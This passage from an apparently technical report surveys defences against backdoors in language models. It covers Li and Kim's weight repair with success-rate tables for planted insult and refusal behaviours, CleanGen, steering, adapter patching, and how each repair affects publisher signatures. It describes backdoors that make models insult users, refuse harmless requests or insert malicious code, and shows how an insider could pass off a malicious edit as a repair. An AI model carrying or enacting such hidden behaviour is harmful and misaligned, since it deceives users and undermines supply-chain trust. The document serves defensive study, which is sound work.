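where the second average runs over all pairs of backdoors i and k. The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

Li and Kim tested five published attacks. Some made the model insult the user, and others made it refuse harmless requests. The table shows the average attack success rate across the five attacks, with plain fine-tuning on 200 clean examples for comparison. The last two columns show results for a defender who can change only an adapter.

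| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Li and Kim | Fine-tuning, adapter only | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 28% | 29% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B, insults | 52% | 52% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82% | 83% | 7% | 52% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 88% | 88% | 26% | 70% | 13% |

This is good evidence that a defender can weaken a backdoor in a language model without finding it. Li and Kim report similar trends for code-writing models with a backdoor that inserts malicious code, the closest match to the coding assistant. But if a backdoor still works 26% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

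The repair did not undo all the damage the attack had done to ordinary skills. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.6% of school mathematics problems with the backdoor and 17.6% after the repair, compared with 23.0% for a model that had never been backdoored. All five attacks were also older than the defence, so their inventors had not designed them to survive it.

### Defences that leave the weights alone

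A user can also keep the suspect model as it is and change how it runs. *CleanGen* (2024) pairs it with a second language model. A backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants, so CleanGen replaces suspicious words with the second model's choices as the suspect model writes. This assumes that the second model does not have the same backdoor, but two coding assistants trained on the same web crawl might both have learned from the same poisoned tutorial site.

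Steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs, has been less successful. Harabor, Ye and colleagues used it to try to switch off backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026). A direction built from the trigger worked better than one built from generic questions, which did no better than random directions, but a user would not know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so developers should check any treated model's writing too.

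### What a repair does to the signature

Changing the weights breaks the match with the publisher's manifest, so the effect on the signature depends on what each defence changes.

| Defence | What it changes | Evidence so far | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local oblivious defence | How the user queries the model | Proofs for simple functions | Still valid |
| Filtering of inputs | What reaches the model | Varies with the filter | Still valid |
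| Replacing suspicious words | What the model writes | Tests on language models | Still valid |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Little effect on language models, mixed results on image classifiers | No longer matches |
| Li and Kim's method | The weights | Tests on language models with up to 13 billion parameters | No longer matches |

Repairing an adapter invalidates only the adapter's signature. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a repair for an adapter within 20 seconds and leaves the base model unchanged.

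 A user can still check the base model against its publisher's signature, but whoever patched the adapter has to sign the new version.

Users cannot tell from a failed check why the files differ. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. The check fails in the same way for one of these models, a carefully repaired model, or a model with a new backdoor. Whoever repairs a model therefore has to sign the result and take responsibility for it. A useful record would include the hash of the original, the repair method and its settings, and the hash of the repaired model.

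Users who rely on that signature have to trust someone new. *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes a service that repairs language models for their owners and is meant to leave clean models almost unchanged. Such a service would have write access to every model it received, so a corrupt employee could plant a backdoor while claiming to remove one.

Some repairs can avoid this problem. Removing a known direction from an adapter is a fixed calculation, so the repairer can publish the direction instead of a new set of weights. Users can verify the publisher's original files, apply the edit themselves and compare the resulting hash with other people's. Repairs that include fine-tuning are harder to check this way, because repeating a run rarely gives identical weights, even without tampering.

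A publisher can also repair its own model before signing, and users then need only one signature. But the released weights will no longer match the recorded hash of the final checkpoint, and a mismatch is also what exposes an insider's edit. The publisher has to record the repair as a step in the release process and have a second person review it. Otherwise an employee could describe a malicious edit as a repair.

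Defences that leave the model's files unchanged still add software that the publisher's signature does not cover. The unsigned wrapper scripts in Arif and colleagues' attack leave the same gap. Whoever supplies the program that filters prompts or replaces words should sign it, along with any second model it uses.
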